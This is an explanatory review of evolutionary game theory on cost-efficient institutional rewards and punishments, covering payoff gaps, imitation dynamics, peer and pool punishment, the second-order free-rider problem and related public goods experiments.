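# Cost-efficient institutional rewards and punishments for sustaining cooperation in populations

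## Cooperation dilemmas, selection and what an institution pays for

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread in a population whose members copy those who do well. Cooperation is one of its oldest problems. A cooperator bears a personal cost to benefit others, while a defector receives the benefit without bearing the cost. In a single encounter between strangers, the defector earns more, so others copy the defector and cooperation disappears, even though everyone would have earned more if it had survived. Kinship, repeated dealings and reputation can prevent this. So can an institution that rewards cooperators or fines defectors, as governments do with subsidies and penalties.

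Rewards and fines cost money, and researchers in one branch of the field study how little an institution can spend and still sustain cooperation. Much of the mathematics comes from Manh Hong Duong of the University of Birmingham, The Anh Han of Teesside University and their co-authors. *Cost efficiency of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* (Duong and Han, 2021) set out the problem in the form their later papers keep, in which an institution wants to sustain a minimum level of cooperation over time at the lowest total cost. To follow the results, a reader needs to understand two games, a rule for how people change their behaviour, and what the institution pays for.

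### Two dilemmas and their payoff gap

In the donation game, two players meet once, and each can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b is larger than c. If both pay, each ends with b − c, and if neither pays, each ends with 0. If only one pays, that player ends with −c and the other gets b. The game is a special case of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the other player does, a player ends with exactly c more by not paying.

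In a large "well-mixed" population, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Let x be the share of cooperators. Any player, cooperator or not, receives b with probability x, so a defector earns bx on average and a cooperator earns bx − c. The difference between them is the payoff gap, d, which here equals c. Because d does not depend on b, raising the benefit to recipients does not make cooperating more attractive in this game.

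The public goods game is the version for groups. Players meet in groups of n, and each can put c into a common pool or put in nothing. The pool grows by a multiplier r, and the group then divides it equally among all n members, contributors or not. A contributor gets rc/n of the contribution back, so the net price of contributing, and the payoff gap, is

d = c − rc/n.

The game is a dilemma when r lies between 1 and n, because members of a group of contributors then earn (r − 1)c each, more than the zero earned in a group of defectors, yet each member still does better by withholding. With n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, full cooperation gives everyone 2, and any one member could gain another 0.4 by withholding. Raising r from 3 to 4 would halve that gain to 0.2. Some papers, such as Sasaki (2013), *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Institutional Incentives and Optional Participation*, use an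 "others-only" variant in which each contribution goes to the other members alone, so the gain from withholding is c whatever the value of r.

In a small population both gaps are slightly larger, because nobody plays against themselves. Take N players of whom i cooperate. A defector has i cooperators among the N − 1 possible partners, and a cooperator has only i − 1. In the donation game the missing partner is worth b/(N − 1), so

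d = c + b/(N − 1).

In the public goods game, the same reasoning gives d = c(1 − r(N − n)/(n(N − 1))). The corrections are modest. For b = 2 and c = 1, the gap is 1.04 in a population of 50 and 1.002 in a population of 1,000. The public goods gap rises from 0.4 to 0.449 at N = 50.

In both games the gap is the same however many people cooperate, which lets Duong and Han solve their models exactly. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025) show in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games* that a two-player game has this property only when the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection add up to the same sum as the two payoffs when one player cooperates and the other defects. In the collective-risk game, where a group that misses a contribution threshold may lose everything, the gap changes as cooperation spreads.

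### Selection as imitation of the better paid

The simplest model of imitation is the replicator equation, which treats the population as infinitely large and free of accidents. Writing P_C and P_D for the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, it reads

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D).

The factor x(1 − x) measures how often a cooperator and a defector come face to face, since copying changes nothing when both already behave alike. Suppose an institution now adds an amount θ to every cooperator's payoff, or subtracts θ from every defector's. Either way the payoff difference becomes θ − d:

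dx/dt = x(1 − x)(θ − d).

Cooperation grows when the incentive θ exceeds the gap d and shrinks when it does not. Wang, Chen and Szolnoki (2019) point out in *Exploring optimal institutional incentives for public cooperation* that this holds for both rewards and punishments.

In the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, the gap d is 1. If half the population cooperates at the start and there is no incentive, the share of cooperators falls below 1% within five units of time (the unit is arbitrary). An incentive of θ = 0.5 halves the rate of decline, but the share still drops to 7.6% by then and keeps falling. With θ = 1.5, the share reaches 92% after five units and passes 99% after about nine. In this model, cooperation eventually takes over the whole population if the incentive is larger than d, and money spent on a smaller incentive is wasted.

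Duong and Han object to using that equation for budgeting because, in a real population, someone will eventually try defecting again for reasons unrelated to payoffs, and the institution has to be ready to resume paying. In the equation, defection cannot return once the last defector has gone, so the institution can stop paying. Their model therefore has a finite population, imperfect imitation and mutation.

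Imitation in it follows the Fermi rule, which Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took over from statistical physics as a way to treat weak and strong selection in one framework. From time to time a player A compares payoffs with a randomly chosen player B, and adopts B's behaviour with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_B − f_A))),

where f_A and f_B are the two payoffs. The parameter β is the selection intensity. At β = 0 the probability is one half whatever the payoffs, so imitation is a coin toss and no incentive of any size can change anything. At β = 1, a player who earns 1 less than the other switches with probability 0.73, and the better-paid player makes the opposite mistake with probability 0.27. At β = 10 such mistakes almost vanish. Traulsen and colleagues also show how the rule connects to the replicator equation. In a very large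 population the share of cooperators changes at the rate x(1 − x) tanh(β(P_C − P_D)/2), which for small β is the replicator equation up to a change in the unit of time. For large β only the sign of the payoff difference counts.

A value of β means little without the units of payoff, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling β. Traulsen and colleagues add up a player's payoffs over all partners, while Duong and Han average them. The numerical Prisoner's Dilemma in the 2006 paper is the donation game with b = 2, c = 1 and 2 added to every payoff, in a population of 20. Each player has 19 partners, so the paper's weakest selection, β = 0.01, corresponds to 0.19 on the averaged scale.

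Mutation enters as a small probability μ that a player switches behaviour at random instead of imitating anyone. Without it, a finite population always ends up uniform, all cooperators or all defectors, and stays there. With rare mutation the population is uniform nearly all the time. Now and then a single mutant appears, and either dies out or spreads until everybody behaves the same way. The second outcome is fixation. When the gap is constant, a lone cooperator among defectors reaches fixation with probability

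ρ_C = (1 − e^(−β(θ − d))) / (1 − e^(−βN(θ − d))),

and the probability for a lone defector among cooperators, ρ_D, is the same expression with d − θ in place of θ − d. If the incentive exactly cancels the gap, both equal 1/N, as pure chance would have it. (The fixation formulas printed in Duong and Han's paper have the sign of the exponent reversed. The ratio of the two probabilities, from which they derive the required incentive, is right.)

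The long-run frequency of cooperation is the share of time that the population spends in the all-cooperator state. It equals ρ_C/(ρ_C + ρ_D), which simplifies to

1 / (1 + e^(−β(N − 1)(θ − d))).

This example again uses b = 2 and c = 1, now with 50 players and β = 0.1. Without an incentive, a lone defector takes over a cooperative population about 9.9% of the time, and a lone cooperator takes over a population of defectors about 0.06% of the time. The population is cooperative for 0.6% of its history. With an incentive of θ = 1.5, a lone cooperator takes over 5.0% of the time and a lone defector 0.5%, and the population is cooperative for 90.5% of its history. The same calculation for other selection intensities gives the following long-run frequencies.

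| Incentive size θ | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 43.4% | 6.6% | almost 0% |
| 1.5 | 55.6% | 90.5% | almost 100% |

The right-hand column reproduces the all-or-nothing outcome of the replicator equation. In the left-hand column, defectors do not win outright even without an incentive, and a reward 50% larger than the cost of cooperating barely secures a majority. An institution therefore needs to know β to predict the effect of its spending. Duong and Han note that β can be estimated from experiments and is usually specific to a population. Because the exponent also contains N − 1, a larger population pushes every entry closer to 0% or 100% for the same β.

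These exact formulas depend on mutation being rare. The review *Social Control and the Social Contract* (Sigmund, Hauert and colleagues, 2010) puts the condition at a mutation rate far below 1/N², which for 50 players means far below 0.0004. This is a strict requirement for most populations of interest. Duong and Han cite work in which the rare-mutation approximation holds well beyond this limit, and *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* (2024) extends the cost functions to general mutation rates, but only numerically.

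### Incentive size, efficiency and the bill

So far θ has been the change in an individual's payoff, which can differ from what the institution spends to produce it. A subsidy office has to pay its staff, for example, while a fine may cost little to impose and greatly reduce the payoff of the person fined. The models give each instrument an efficiency, the payoff change produced by one unit of spending. With efficiency a for rewards and b̂ for punishments (the hat distinguishes it from the benefit b), raising a cooperator's payoff by θ costs θ/a, and lowering a defector's by θ costs θ/b̂.

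Papers differ on what θ denotes. In Duong and Han's paper, θ is the amount the target receives or loses, and the institution pays θ/a or θ/b̂. In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2026) instead let θ be what the institution spends per target, and the target's payoff changes by aθ. An earlier paper from the same group, *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2025), uses the first meaning for costs and the second for welfare.

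The two meanings of θ coincide at an efficiency of 1, which Duong and Han assume for their results, but differ at any other efficiency. Suppose a = 2 and cooperators need 1.5 more. Under the first meaning, θ is 1.5 and the institution spends 0.75. Under the second, θ is 0.75, and using 1.5 by mistake would give each cooperator 3, twice what is needed. The 2026 welfare paper contains an error of this kind. Its formula for the smallest sufficient incentive divides only one of its two terms by a, when the payoff gap should be divided too. From here on, θ means the payoff change that reaches the target.

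Under a fixed-size incentive, every target gets the same θ, so a round costs the institution θ/a times the number of cooperators if it rewards, or θ/b̂ times the number of defectors if it punishes. In a population of 50, with θ = 1.5 and efficiencies a = b̂ = 1, rewarding 10 cooperators costs 15 a round and rewarding 40 costs 60. Rewards therefore cost more as cooperation spreads, whereas punishment costs less, falling to 15 a round when 10 defectors remain.

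Under a fixed-budget incentive, the institution sets a total that the targets divide. In *First carrot, then stick*, Chen, Sasaki and colleagues (2015) give each group of n players a total proportional to its size, which its cooperators share as rewards or its defectors share as penalties. The institution's spending is therefore predictable, but the incentive per target, θ, varies. Suppose a group of five has a budget of 1, with r = 3 and c = 1 as before, so that the gap is 0.4. A lone cooperator collects the whole 1, which is more than the gap, but five cooperators collect only 0.2 each, too little to keep any of them from defecting. Likewise, a lone defector loses 1, but five defectors lose only 0.2 each and keep defecting. In a large population, the average reward falls smoothly by a factor of n as cooperation goes from rare to universal. A fixed budget thus gives a strong incentive when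 there are few targets and a weak one when there are many, so its results must be recalculated before they are applied to fixed-size schemes.

### Who funds the sanctions

Players can fund the sanctions themselves. Sigmund and colleagues distinguish peer punishment, in which individuals pay to fine free-riders afterwards, from pool punishment, in which individuals pay in advance into a fund that will do the fining, as when settlers hire a sheriff. Both arrangements are themselves vulnerable to free-riding. Someone who cooperates but leaves the sanctioning to others still benefits from it, and this second-order free-rider earns more than the punishers, so imitation works against punishment.

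An outside institution does not have this difficulty. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) defines it as taking no part in the game and not being subject to selection, so it always acts and nobody can outcompete it. That is a strong assumption, and it leaves open where the budget comes from. In Sasaki's model, for example, a central authority does the sanctioning, which removes the second-order problem, but the participants pay the authority an entrance fee. Duong and Han acknowledge that who contributes to the budget is itself a social dilemma, and they set it aside to ask how best to spend an existing budget.

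Even with the funding settled, schemes that change behaviour equally can differ widely in cost. In an example that Chen and colleagues take from the sociologist Pamela Oliver, an arts fund that needs gifts from only 5% of the population can thank the donors by printing their names in a programme, whereas punishing the 95% who gave nothing would be absurd. When nearly everybody has to contribute, as with taxes, it makes more sense to punish the few who do not than to reward everyone who does. An institution has to weigh the payoff change per target, its efficiency, the number of targets and how long it must keep paying, and improving one can worsen another. Solving the long-run formula above for θ gives the smallest uniform incentive that guarantees a required cooperation level ω, but a larger incentive can cost less in total because the institution may not have to pay for as long. The problem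 is to find the scheme that reaches ω for the least money.

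## Peer punishment and the second-order free-rider problem

Players who fine each other need no outside budget. In peer punishment, each punisher sees who contributed, then imposes a fine F on every defector in the group and pays a cost k per fine. A defector who meets three punishers loses 3F, and a punisher who meets three defectors pays 3k. In the models, nobody receives the fines or the punishers' payments.

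### Why punishers lose ground

*Via Freedom to Coercion* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2007) studies the public goods game from the previous section, with groups of five, a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 3. It adds a fine of 1 that costs the punisher 0.3. These values give the following payoffs, where a "cooperator" contributes but does not punish.

| Group of five | Punisher | Cooperator | Defector |
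|---|---|---|---|
| 4 cooperators, 1 defector | – | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 punishers, 1 cooperator, 1 defector | 1.1 | 1.4 | −0.6 |
| 1 punisher, 4 defectors | −1.6 | – | −0.4 |
| 4 punishers, 1 cooperator | 2.0 | 2.0 | – |

Fines make defecting worse than contributing. With three punishers in the group, the defector earns −0.6, compared with 2 had it contributed. But the cooperator, who contributes without punishing and is therefore the second-order free-rider, earns 1.4, while the punishers earn only 1.1. In a large population, the cooperators' average advantage over punishers is 1.2 times the share of defectors. Players who copy higher earners therefore stop punishing but keep contributing. As punishers become rarer, the average fine shrinks. Once they make up less than 10% of the population, it falls below the 0.4 that a player gains by not contributing, and defectors return.

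Punishers cannot easily recover after that. A lone punisher among defectors earns −1.6, while nearly all the defectors earn 0. In a population of only punishers and defectors, punishers must make up about 31% before they earn more than defectors. Hauert and colleagues quote the game theorist Andrew Colman's complaint that the field had replaced the problem of explaining cooperation with the problem of explaining why anyone punishes.

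### What people do in the laboratory

People punish others even at a cost to themselves. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, the working paper behind a 2000 journal article, Fehr and Gächter (1999) put 112 students into groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens a round and could keep them or invest them in a project that paid every member 0.4 tokens for each token invested. An invested token thus cost the investor a net 0.6 tokens and earned the group 1.6. In the rounds with punishment, students saw each member's contribution and could assign up to ten points to anyone. Each point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10%. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

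Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. "Partners" stayed in one group throughout, while "strangers" joined a new random group every round. The table gives average contributions out of 20.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

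In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the partners contributed everything. Players who cared only about their own money would not have contributed in any round, because they would never pay to punish in the last round and so, reasoning backwards, would not punish in any earlier one. Players mostly punished people who gave less than the rest of the group, and punished them more the larger the shortfall. Among partners, 89% of the low contributors who were punished gave more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. Fehr and Gächter also ran two sessions in which no two players ever met twice, so a punisher could not gain if the target later gave more, and the pattern hardly changed. They think anger is the motive. When they described a free-rider to 33 other people, the median anger rating was 6 on a scale of 1 to 7.

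In 2002 the same two researchers published a second experiment, in which punishment had a simpler price. Players could pay one money unit to take three from the person they punished, according to Macmillan's textbook figure *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*. Cooperation rose from trial to trial when players could punish and fell when they could not.

These experiments show that many people will pay to punish strangers. They are much weaker evidence on whether this behavior would survive many generations of imitation, which the argument above denies, and Fehr and Gächter leave the evolutionary question open. They also found that in the first round, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. Partners earned more with punishment by the fourth round, but strangers only by the ninth. By the last round, the gains were roughly 20% for partners and 10% for strangers.

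Punishment was also slow to pay off in other experiments. *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2017) reports on 404 students in Auckland who played in groups of four, where each player earned NZ$1 a round if everyone contributed in full. Over the first ten rounds after punishment became available, partners averaged $0.65, against $0.68 in groups with no intervention. When the experimenters instead read out a message before each round asking everyone to contribute in full, partners averaged $0.90. In a longer version with 20 rounds after the change, the effect of the message faded, and by the last round partners with punishment earned $0.75, against $0.62 with the message. The paper also cites a 50-round experiment by Gächter and others in which punishment clearly paid off. Once players believe the threat of punishment, it can sustain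 cooperation by itself, and fines become rare.

Some people also punish cooperators. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter compared groups from cities around the world in 2008. According to National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders*, this "antisocial punishment" was largely absent in many places, but players in Saudi Arabia, Greece and Oman punished generous contributors as readily as free-riders. Cooperation in those groups did not decline, but it never reached the level of groups that punished only free-riders, and in the tenth round players in Athens and Riyadh contributed only about a third of their money. The most heavily punished players were the most likely to punish antisocially, which suggests they wanted revenge. Players in Boston, the most generous, took home more than 2.5 times as much as those in Muscat, the least generous.

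Hauert and colleagues' model leaves out retaliation, which would leave punishers worse off. Suppose the defector in the group with three punishers and one cooperator can tell who imposed the fines and fines each punisher in return. Each punisher's payoff drops from 1.1 to 0.1, while the cooperator, who fined no one, keeps 1.4. The advantage of not punishing grows from 0.3 to 1.3.

### Fining the non-punishers

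One remedy is to fine cooperators who do not punish. In the same group, without retaliation, a fine of 1 from each punisher would cut the cooperator's payoff from 1.4 to −1.6 and each punisher's from 1.1 to 0.8. But a punisher who fines the defector and spares the cooperator still earns 1.1. To stop that, others have to fine this player too, then fine anyone who fails to do so, and so on indefinitely. A single rule requiring everyone to fine whoever breaks it, including those who fail to fine, would end the regress. Hauert and colleagues accept that such a norm is stable once most people follow it. However, it cannot explain how the first punishers spread, since they would have even more people to fine.

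Punishing non-punishers also requires identifying them, which is rarely possible when cooperation is going well. In the last row of the payoff table, punishers and the cooperator all earn 2 because there is no defector to punish, so nobody can tell them apart. If 1% of a large population defects, a punisher and a non-punisher who meet in a group of five will have a defector among the other three members only about 3% of the time, and otherwise the non-punisher goes unnoticed.

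When punishers and cooperators who don't punish earn equal payoffs, imitation favours neither, and their numbers drift at random. A lone non-punisher among 99 punishers has a 1% chance of eventually replacing them all. The drift is slow, but selection does not oppose it, and defectors can invade once punishers are rare enough. Sigmund and colleagues calculate that, when contributions go only to the other group members, punishers must make up more than c/((n − 1)F) of a population without defectors to keep defectors out. With a contribution (c) of 1, groups (n) of eight and a fine (F) of 0.2, that is 71%. A fine of 1 would lower it to 14%.

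Adding fines for non-punishers barely changed the results of either team's simulations, because defectors, punishers and non-punishers are rarely all present at once when mutation is rare. Hauert and colleagues found that frequent mutation can help, since a steady supply of new defectors keeps punishers active and stops non-punishers from undermining them. Pool punishment does not depend on this, because everyone can see who has paid into the fund.

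### Letting people stay out

Hauert and colleagues' solution is to make the game optional. Players who opt out neither contribute to the pool nor share in it, and they earn a fixed income of 1. This is more than the 0 they would earn in a group of defectors but less than the 2 they would earn in a group of contributors.

Without punishers, the option to stay out produces a cycle. When defectors are common, people do better to stay out. When most people stay out, the few participants form small groups, and in a group of two a contributor gets back 1.5 for each 1 contributed, and so gains by contributing. Cooperators then spread, groups grow, and defecting becomes the better choice again. In the long run, the population is made up of cooperators 39% of the time, defectors 13% and non-participants 48%. Sigmund and colleagues find the same cycle when contributors get nothing back from their own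 contributions, so it does not depend on the dilemma disappearing in small groups.

Punishers can spread when most people are not participating, because there are few defectors to fine. In a population of 100, a lone punisher or a lone cooperator takes over a population of non-participants with probability 0.07. A lone defector takes over a population of cooperators with probability 0.08, and a lone non-participant takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.25. A lone non-punisher takes over a population of punishers with probability only 0.01, so the population leaves the punishing state much more slowly than the others. It spends 72% of its time as punishers, 14% as cooperators, 9% as non-participants and 5% as defectors. With compulsory participation and the same parameter values, it spends nearly all its time as defectors, since no other strategy can invade.

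So even with the option to leave, non-punishers still drift in and punishment collapses from time to time, but non-participation gives the population a way back. In this model, if punishers also fine people who stay out, the time the population spends as punishers falls from 72% to 40%, because punishers now give up some of their payoff to fine the people they need to replace.

Optional participation works only if the income from staying out is neither too low nor too high, and people cannot opt out of some problems. Hauert and colleagues give the climate as an example. Shin, Vallury and colleagues (2022), in *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection*, tested optional participation in a population of 128 groups, where groups with more cooperators tend to take over groups with fewer. Contributors earn between 0.8 and 1.3, depending on how many others cooperate. Optional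 participation raised cooperation only in groups of 80 or more, and only when those who stayed out earned between 0.8 and 1.0. When they earned 1.05, cooperation fell sharply because punishers left along with the defectors. In groups of 60 or fewer, optional participation tended to reduce cooperation regardless of the income from staying out. It is therefore a less general solution than the single-population model suggests.

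### Waiting for a quorum

In 2010, Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles proposed another way for punishers to start from small numbers. In their model, punishers first signal that they are willing to punish, and they punish only if enough others signal too. The total cost of punishing a defector also falls as more people join in. They found that this kind of punishment can spread when rare and raise the group's average payoff.

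A quorum helps punishers in the group of five. Suppose they contribute and fine defectors only if at least two punishers are present. A lone punisher among four defectors then earns 0, as the defectors do, minus any signaling cost, whereas an unconditional punisher would earn −1.6. With two punishers and three defectors, each punisher earns −0.7 in the first round and each defector earns −0.8. If the defectors respond by contributing, everyone earns 2 in every later round, and the punishers recover their loss in the second round. This requires groups that stay together, because if a group dissolves after one round, the punishers bear the cost of reforming defectors whose later contributions benefit other people.

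It also requires punishers to be in the same group. If they are 1% of the population and groups form at random, a punisher shares a group with another punisher only about 4% of the time. Whether punishers spread then depends on how much signaling reduces their payoff and how many rounds successful groups last, or on whether punishers tend to group together.

A quorum reduces but does not eliminate the incentive to leave punishment to others. In a group with exactly two punishers, one who stops saves the cost of occasionally imposing a fine but loses 2 a round when the threat disappears and contributions stop. With three punishers, one can stop at no loss, so non-punishers can persist alongside them. The signal must also be reliable, because a player who signals but leaves the fining to others is a second-order free-rider.

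## Pool punishment, where sanctions are paid for in advance

Paying in advance is harder to fake than signalling a willingness to punish. Many small communities enforce their rules by collecting a fee from members and hiring somebody to catch offenders. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described such self-financed arrangements for mountain meadows, irrigation systems and inshore fisheries. Toshio Yamagishi's 1986 experiment, the first on public goods with punishment, also used a fund. More than a decade later, students in Fehr and Gächter's experiments fined each other directly.

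Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, built an evolutionary model in which such a fund competes with peer punishment.

### How the fund works

The game is the "others-only" public goods game from the first section, with groups of five, a contribution of 1 and a multiplier of 3. A player who stays out earns 1 whatever the others do. A pool punisher contributes 1 and pays a fee G of 0.7 into the fund before the game begins. Each defector then pays a fine of 0.7 for every pool punisher in the group, or 2.8 if there are four. In a stricter version, cooperators who did not pay the fee face the same fine as defectors.

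These values give the following payoffs.

| Group of five | Pool punisher | Cooperator | Defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pool punishers | 1.3 | – | – |
| 4 pool punishers, 1 cooperator, fund fines defectors only | 1.3 | 2.0 | – |
| 4 pool punishers, 1 cooperator, fund also fines non-payers | 1.3 | −0.8 | – |
| 4 pool punishers, 1 defector | 0.55 | – | 0.2 |
| 1 pool punisher, 4 defectors | −1.7 | – | 0.05 |

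When the fund fines only defectors, a cooperator who skips the fee earns 0.7 more than those who pay it, so players who copy higher earners stop paying, which is the second-order problem again. Under the stricter version, a cooperator loses 2.1 by skipping the fee.

Pool punishers, like peer punishers, struggle to get started among defectors. In a population of only pool punishers and defectors, the punishers earn more only once they make up about 61%. Among cooperators they need about 25%, even when non-payers are fined. They can get started among people who stay out of the game. A lone pool punisher in a population of non-participants has nobody to play with and earns 1 like everyone else, so chance decides whether a second one appears. When two of them meet, each earns 1.3, and the others start to copy them. This requires the payoff from full cooperation, minus the fee, to exceed the payoff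 from staying out, so a fee above 1 would prevent it here. If participation is compulsory, the population ends up as defectors whichever version of the fund is available.

### Why non-payers cannot hide

In a population of peer punishers, players who would never punish go unnoticed as long as everyone contributes, so they can spread by chance. With a fund, players choose whether to pay before anyone knows if there will be a defector, so non-payers can be identified in every game. Under the stricter fund, a lone non-payer among 99 pool punishers earns −0.8 while the others earn 1.3, so imitation removes the non-payer.

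Sigmund and colleagues work out how much time a population spends in each state when players always copy those with higher payoffs and mutation is very rare. Players can cooperate, defect or stay out, and the table shows what happens in a population of 100 when they can also punish.

| Punishment available | Fines for defectors only | Fines for non-punishers too |
|---|---|---|
| Pool only | 14% pool punishers, 29% each for cooperators, defectors and non-participants | 100% pool punishers |
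| Peer only | 94% peer punishers | 94% peer punishers |
| Both | 95% peer punishers, 0.3% pool punishers | 100% pool punishers |

Without second-order fines, pool punishers dominate only briefly in each cycle, because cooperators replace them, defectors replace cooperators and non-participants replace defectors. With second-order fines, no single newcomer can do better than a population of pool punishers, so pool punishers remain dominant. Peer punishers again gain nothing from second-order fines.

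Pool punishers cannot drive out peer punishers, although the last cell of the table could suggest that they do, because in a population of peer punishers they would be paying a fee for nothing. They take over after peer punishment has collapsed by itself, as it does from time to time, and people have chosen not to take part. From there the two kinds of punisher are equally likely to establish themselves, so about half of these collapses end in pool punishment, which then lasts.

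The 100% figures apply in the limit of strong imitation and rare mutation. In simulations where players imitate almost at random, all strategies are about equally common. When both kinds of punishment are available and only defectors face fines, a mutation rate of about 0.01 is enough to destroy cooperation and leave mostly non-participants. Pool punishment with second-order fines persists at much higher mutation rates.

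### What the fund costs when nobody defects

Pool punishers keep paying into the punishment fund even when there are no defectors left to fine. In the model, each contributes 0.7 a round, or 3.5 for a group of five, and so earns 1.3 in a fully cooperative population, where peer punishers would earn 2. Staying out pays 1, so the fund takes 0.7 of the extra 1 that each person would gain from cooperating. Sigmund and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for stability.

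The size of that sacrifice depends on the fee, however, which they chose and which the model treats as separate from the fine. With a fee of 0.1 and the same fine, the fund would be at least as stable and everyone would earn 1.9. The cost of stability to a community therefore depends on how large a fine each unit of money buys, which is the efficiency of punishment defined earlier.

The model also favors the fund, because the same fees cover full fines on any number of offenders. A real fund can run short, and then the order of fines matters. In the first experiment of *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, cooperation depended on fining non-payers before defectors. Few people refused to pay under that order, so the fund had money left to fine defectors. When defectors were fined first, too few players paid into the fund for it to punish them all. In a second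 experiment with plentiful resources, the order made no difference.

### Funds that punish cooperators, and funds that people can see

In *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012), Matjaž Perc studied pool punishment in structured populations, where players interact with neighbours instead of with anybody. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues list the paper among the studies that support this conclusion in *Democratic decisions establish stable authorities that overcome the paradox of second-order punishment* (2014), so it does not seem to depend on everyone mixing with everyone else.

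García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, let players set up funds to fine cooperators as well as defectors. Earlier models allowed only funds that fine defectors, although some people in laboratory experiments do punish cooperators. The fee is again 0.7, and each supporter of a fund adds 1.5 to the fine. The funds never fine people for not paying the fee, so the second-order problem remains in full.

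In the first version of the model, players cannot see which funds exist. A defector can pay a fee to support an "antisocial" fund, which fines contributors. Paying can help these defectors spread because imitation depends on relative payoffs, and once they make up more than about 12% of the population, the fines cost the average contributor more than the fee costs each of them. They never become common, but they help to push cooperators out. Adding antisocial funds raises the share of non-participants from 44% to 46% and that of defectors by about four points, while cooperation falls by about six points.

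The result changes when players learn which funds exist before they decide whether to contribute. Players can combine any choice of funds to support with any response to the funds that exist, or they can stay out, which gives 65 strategies. Populations repeatedly evolve toward a mixture of two of them. Supporters pay for a fund that fines defectors, and they also contribute. Opportunists pay nothing toward the fund and contribute only if at least one other group member has paid for it.

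A supporter always earns 2 − 0.7 = 1.3. If x is the share of opportunists, an opportunist has at least one supporter among four partners with probability 1 − x⁴ and then earns 2, and otherwise earns 0 because nobody contributes. The two payoffs are equal when

x = (0.7/2)^(1/4) ≈ 0.77.

About 23% of the population then supports the fund, and 73% of groups have one and cooperate. If supporters became rarer, paying the fee would become the better choice, and their numbers would recover. A player who backs an antisocial fund in this population earns at most 0.8, and someone who defects despite the fund pays the fine. The option to stay out is also no longer needed for cooperation to start. In a population of defectors nobody sees a fund, so players who would contribute if there were one earn the same as the rest and can spread by chance. Once they have spread, a single supporter among them does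 well.

So a visible fund can sustain a good deal of cooperation without second-order fines, though it is not clearly more efficient. Groups spend about 0.8 on the fund on average, compared with 3.5 when all five members pay, but the 27% of groups without a fund earn nothing, so average income is 1.3 in both cases. Requiring two supporters per group raises the share of supporters to 43% but barely changes the share of groups with a fund, which is 72%.

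### Choosing to live under sanctions

Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach asked in 2006 whether people would choose a community with sanctions over one without. Their 84 participants played 30 rounds in seven groups of 12. In each round, participants joined one of the two communities and decided how many of their 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among the members of that community. Everyone then received 20 more tokens, which members of the community with sanctions could use to reward or punish each other. Each token spent this way either gave the recipient one token or took away three.

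*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) tests people's willingness to submit to sanctions rather than the workings of a fund, since members imposed the sanctions personally. Most participants avoided the sanctioning community at first, and heavy fines reduced earnings in its early rounds. By the last round, 93% had joined it. They contributed 19.3 tokens on average and earned 51.4, compared with 3.2 and 41.9 in the other community. Full cooperation without any sanctions would have earned them 52. In a follow-up with a community that could only punish, new participants who were told about these results joined more readily and lost less to fines.

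The original result came from only seven groups, so it needed checking. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the criteria the team had registered beforehand for the number of people choosing sanctions, their contributions and their profits. In Oxford, only 64% chose the sanctioning community in the last round, and they earned hardly more than the others. In Warsaw, 83% did, but their profits were not statistically significantly higher. The preference for sanctions is therefore fairly robust, but the financial benefit is less so.

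### Fund or peer punishment

*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested the model's predictions on 20 groups of five volunteers. Players could receive €0.40 a round for staying out, or join and contribute either €0.50 or nothing. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and shared them among the participants. Peer punishers paid €0.50 for each person they fined, while pool punishers paid €0.50 in advance to a fund that the instructions called the "police". Either way, an offender lost €1.00 per punisher. After two practice games, the groups played 25 rounds, and from round 11 contributors who did not punish faced the same fine as defectors.

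In the six groups that had only peer punishment, the new rule made no significant difference. A majority of players used peer punishment in 27% of the last ten rounds, because there was seldom anybody to punish. In the six groups with only a fund, few players paid at first. After the rule changed, a majority paid in 83% of the last ten rounds and contributions rose. In the eight groups with both, a majority paid into the fund in 87.5% of those rounds, and peer punishment fell almost to zero. With so few groups, only the 87.5% figure is significantly above half. Since the peer-only groups hardly changed at round 11, experience alone probably does not explain the shift.

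The cost of punishment was also close to what the model implies. In the fund-only groups, average earnings fell by about a third, to roughly €0.51 a round. Members of a group can earn at most €0.55 each if everyone contributes and pays for the police, compared with €1.05 if they cooperate without punishing.

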